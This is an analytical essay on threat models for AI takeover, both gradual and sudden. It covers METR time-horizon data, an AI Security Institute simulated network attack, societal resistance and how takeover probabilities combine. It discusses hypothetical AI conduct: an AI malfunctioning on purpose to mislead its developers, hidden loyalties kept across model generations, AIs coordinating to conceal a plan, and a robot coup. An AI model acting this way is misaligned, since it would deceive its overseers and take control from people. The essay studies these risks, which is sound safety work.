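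Several readers who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong thought its argument revealed little useful limit on an AI's power. People cope with weather they can't predict by preparing for whatever comes. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still control it, without trying to predict its whole path. An AI could similarly choose plans that work without a detailed forecast, or watch events and adjust.

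Regular correction keeps errors from compounding. An error that doubles every day grows about a billionfold in 30 days, but if someone measures it each day and brings it back to its original size, it never more than doubles. The correction has to continue, however. One LessWrong commenter suggested that if an AI can influence someone only by intervening repeatedly, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. People also correct things, and may undo the AI's influence faster than the AI can restore it.

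Chaos therefore counts most against plans that depend on people reacting in a particular way long after the AI has lost contact with them. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI deliberately malfunctions to mislead its developers in a way that benefits its successor. The AI would have to predict how they would interpret the malfunction, and it could not correct them if they drew a different conclusion. A robot coup that lasts an hour is far less vulnerable to chaos because errors have little time to grow.

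Accumulation is also less exposed to chaos because the average behaviour of a simple chaotic system can stay predictable even when its details don't, as Heninger and Johnson accept. In the same way, a navy can predict its total sinkings but not the result of each raid. In more complicated systems, the average itself can change unpredictably, as the U-boats' success rate did in 1943. This unpredictability doesn't prevent a gradual loss of human control, which can happen without anyone forecasting it, but it does make it hard for anyone to know that the trend will continue for 50 years.

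### How reliably AI systems finish long tasks

Tests of AI agents provide evidence about long chains of actions. METR measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If *T* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*).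 This equals 0.8 when *t* is about 0.32*T*, so the 80 per cent horizon should be roughly a third of the 50 per cent horizon.

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could complete 59-minute tasks 50 per cent of the time and 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.25 between the shorter and longer task lengths. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate throughout each task, it would have completed 93-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time.

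A low ratio means that success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. Tasks of the same length probably differ in how hard they are for an AI, which may lack a skill needed for some short tasks and find some long ones easy. The two assumptions give very different results for long chains of steps. For a 48-hour task, about ten times Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon, a constant failure rate implies success about once in 1,000 attempts, while the kind of curve that METR fits to its results implies about one in five. Neither figure is a sound forecast, because most of the tasks that METR tested were far shorter. But the gap between them shows that it is risky to treat a takeover as a fixed number of steps that are all equally likely to fail.

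More recent models are too capable for these tests to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR said that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it had no good way to test how the strongest models would do on work that takes a person weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AI agents finished it in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would imply success rates of about 96 and 98 per cent per step. Over 100 such steps, the first rate would give a 2 per cent chance of finishing and the second a 20 per cent chance. With only ten runs in each test, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance alone about 18 per cent of the time.

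The simulated network had no active defenders, and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. If a run failed, the testers could start again. In a real takeover attempt, an early failure might lead people to shut down every copy of the AI. But the tests could also understate the danger, because an attacker might run many copies. Ten independent attempts with a 30 per cent chance each would produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time, though the attempts would not be independent if the first failure alerted the defenders. Controlling a country would also take far more than completing an attack on one company.

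### Whether society would push back

A gradual process can lead to takeover without completing any particular chain of steps, but only if people fail to reverse it. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios neglect this condition. He finds that the feedback described in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes matters worse. In his view, both treat people as passive, although people who feel threatened by a technology often organise against it.

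His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the textile workers.

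Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance also has to change the outcome, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile mills went on mechanising. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on AI in their contract, partly because the studios still needed them.

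Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that this kind of leverage could disappear. Automated forces would be less likely than human ones to refuse to put down a revolt, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew. They also warn that using one institution to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

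A simple model shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose people begin with full control over a country's decisions and lose 5 per cent of their remaining share each year, while society wins back some of what was lost. These rates are invented, and they matter less than whether society's ability to correct the trend shrinks along with people's influence.

| How society responds | People's share after 50 years | Share in the long run |
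|---|---|---|
| It wins nothing back | 8% | 0% |
| It wins back 5% of the lost share each year | 50% | 50% |
| It starts with the same ability, which shrinks along with people's influence | 28% | 0% |
| It starts with twice that ability, which also shrinks | 52% | 50% |

In the second row, resistance grows as people lose more, and the decline stops halfway. This is close to what Jedlička expects from negative feedback. In the third row, people still resist, but they have less and less to resist with, and their share falls towards zero. This is closer to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The fourth row shows that the decline can still stop if the response is strong enough early on. Evidence that people protest against AI fits every row except the first, so it can't settle which is right. It would be more useful to know whether unions, courts and voters lose leverage as automation spreads.

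Jedlička also objects that AI will spread differently in different countries. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that a country which insists on human officials and soldiers will fall behind its rivals. If they are right, even a cautious country would have to keep up or find allies. A global loss of control is less likely if large countries can slow down without becoming weak.

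Backlash could also create dangers. Jedlička thinks an attempted revolt might fail and strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that takeover attempts might happen whatever the public does. A conflict between supporters and opponents of AI could even be the shock that sets off a collapse in Kasirzadeh's or Christiano's scenario.

### Keeping the same aims for years

When an AI directs a cumulative strategy, someone or something has to keep it going in the same direction. Jedlička expects early choices about training data and instructions to leave lasting traces in later models, which makes some continuity plausible. But a company may change its methods, and its rivals will make other choices. A hidden aim has to survive every new generation of AI, as the secret loyalty in Forethought's coup scenario must.

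Using more AI systems also raises the risk that a plan will be discovered, just as involving more people does in a human plot. A plan that uses 1,000 AIs could still go ahead if 50 of them stopped cooperating, but it might fail if just one revealed it. If the systems were copies of one model, their failures would be closely correlated, so all of them might keep the secret or many might reveal it together.

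A patient AI could reduce the risk of its plan being revealed by telling few other systems about it, but it would then have less control over what those systems did. A takeover by many AIs over many years is more plausible if each wants more influence for itself, as in Part II of Christiano's essay, because there is no common plan to reveal.

### Whether lawful accumulation would be a catastrophe

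Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs may gain most of the world's wealth and power but doubts that this must be bad for people. Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, he compared people with the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost relative influence but did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. He added that AIs might deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains would count too.

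Barnett had raised a related complaint in April 2024, in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He thought "disempowerment" was too vague because it could describe both a world in which people suffer real harm and one in which they live very well but receive less than 1 per cent of all income.

Growth can raise living standards while people's share of income shrinks, but it can't produce more land. If their share fell from 100 to 1 per cent and the price of land rose as fast as the economy, they could afford only a hundredth of the land they could before. How well they lived would depend on how much of what they needed was scarce and whether anything protected their access to it.

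Barnett relies on law for that protection. In the discussion of the same paper, he pointed out that retired people live on savings and pensions without working, and that individuals rarely fear being robbed by the rest of society, even though each is much weaker than it. But retired people live among workers who expect to grow old and voters who have parents. Governments also enforce property rights, so a shareholder's income is secure only while the government is willing to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property and revoked rights before, even when they needed their people's labour.

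Many British aristocrats kept their estates as their political power declined, but many French ones lost their land in the 1790s, and some lost their lives. Humans' decline relative to AI might also turn out either way, so it is a serious risk but not a catastrophe in itself.

Losing power to AI could count as a takeover even if people lived comfortably, as long as they were unable to take that power back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since AI that reliably served people's interests might be less selfish and more competent than human leaders. Many people would accept that trade if they could reverse it. If they couldn't, its value would be much harder to judge, because they would have to be right about the AI's aims the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares say a sudden takeover would place the same demand on AI safety.

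### Why the probabilities don't simply add up

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the gradual route to takeover as a danger that remains in worlds that would have survived the faster threats. Someone might give a sudden takeover a 60 per cent chance and a gradual one 70 per cent. If the 70 per cent applies only to the worlds that escape a sudden takeover, the combined chance is 60 + 0.4 × 70, or 88 per cent. Adding the two chances would be wrong, because the total would be 130 per cent.

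A shared cause also affects the combined risk from several routes to takeover. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that developers build powerful AIs with harmful aims and that, if they do, each of two routes independently has a 40 per cent chance of leading to takeover. Each route then has a 12 per cent chance overall. Adding these gives 24 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 19 per cent. Preventing developers from building powerful AIs with harmful aims would remove both risks.

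Researchers disagree about how much the routes share. Kulveit and colleagues think that even AIs that follow their designers' intentions could leave humans powerless, because companies and states would still have reasons to replace people with AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is much more sceptical, guessing that such routes are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also asks why people couldn't deal with gradual problems as they appeared. One possible answer, given in the table of society's responses, is that people may have lost much of their ability to respond by then.

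Many scenarios also fit more than one category. *AI 2027* describes years of growing dependence and ends with a biological attack, so an analyst could count it twice, as both gradual and sudden. The analyst could avoid this by classifying each scenario by the event that makes human control impossible to recover.

Blocking one route to takeover doesn't always reduce the overall chance of takeover by that route's full chance of success. For example, an AI might be able to attempt only one of two plans, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with a 40 per cent chance. If people make the better plan impossible, the AI switches to the other, so its chance of success falls by only ten percentage points.

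The largest interaction between the two strategies may be that gradual change makes a decisive stroke easier. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that armies, power stations and government offices come to depend on AI, and that a sudden takeover has a 30 per cent chance if they do and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance of a sudden takeover is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 2, or about 13 per cent, and 12 of those percentage points come from the case where they depend on AI. If people kept control of their armies and infrastructure, the chance would fall to 2 per cent, even if they did nothing to make the AI less capable or to learn its goals.
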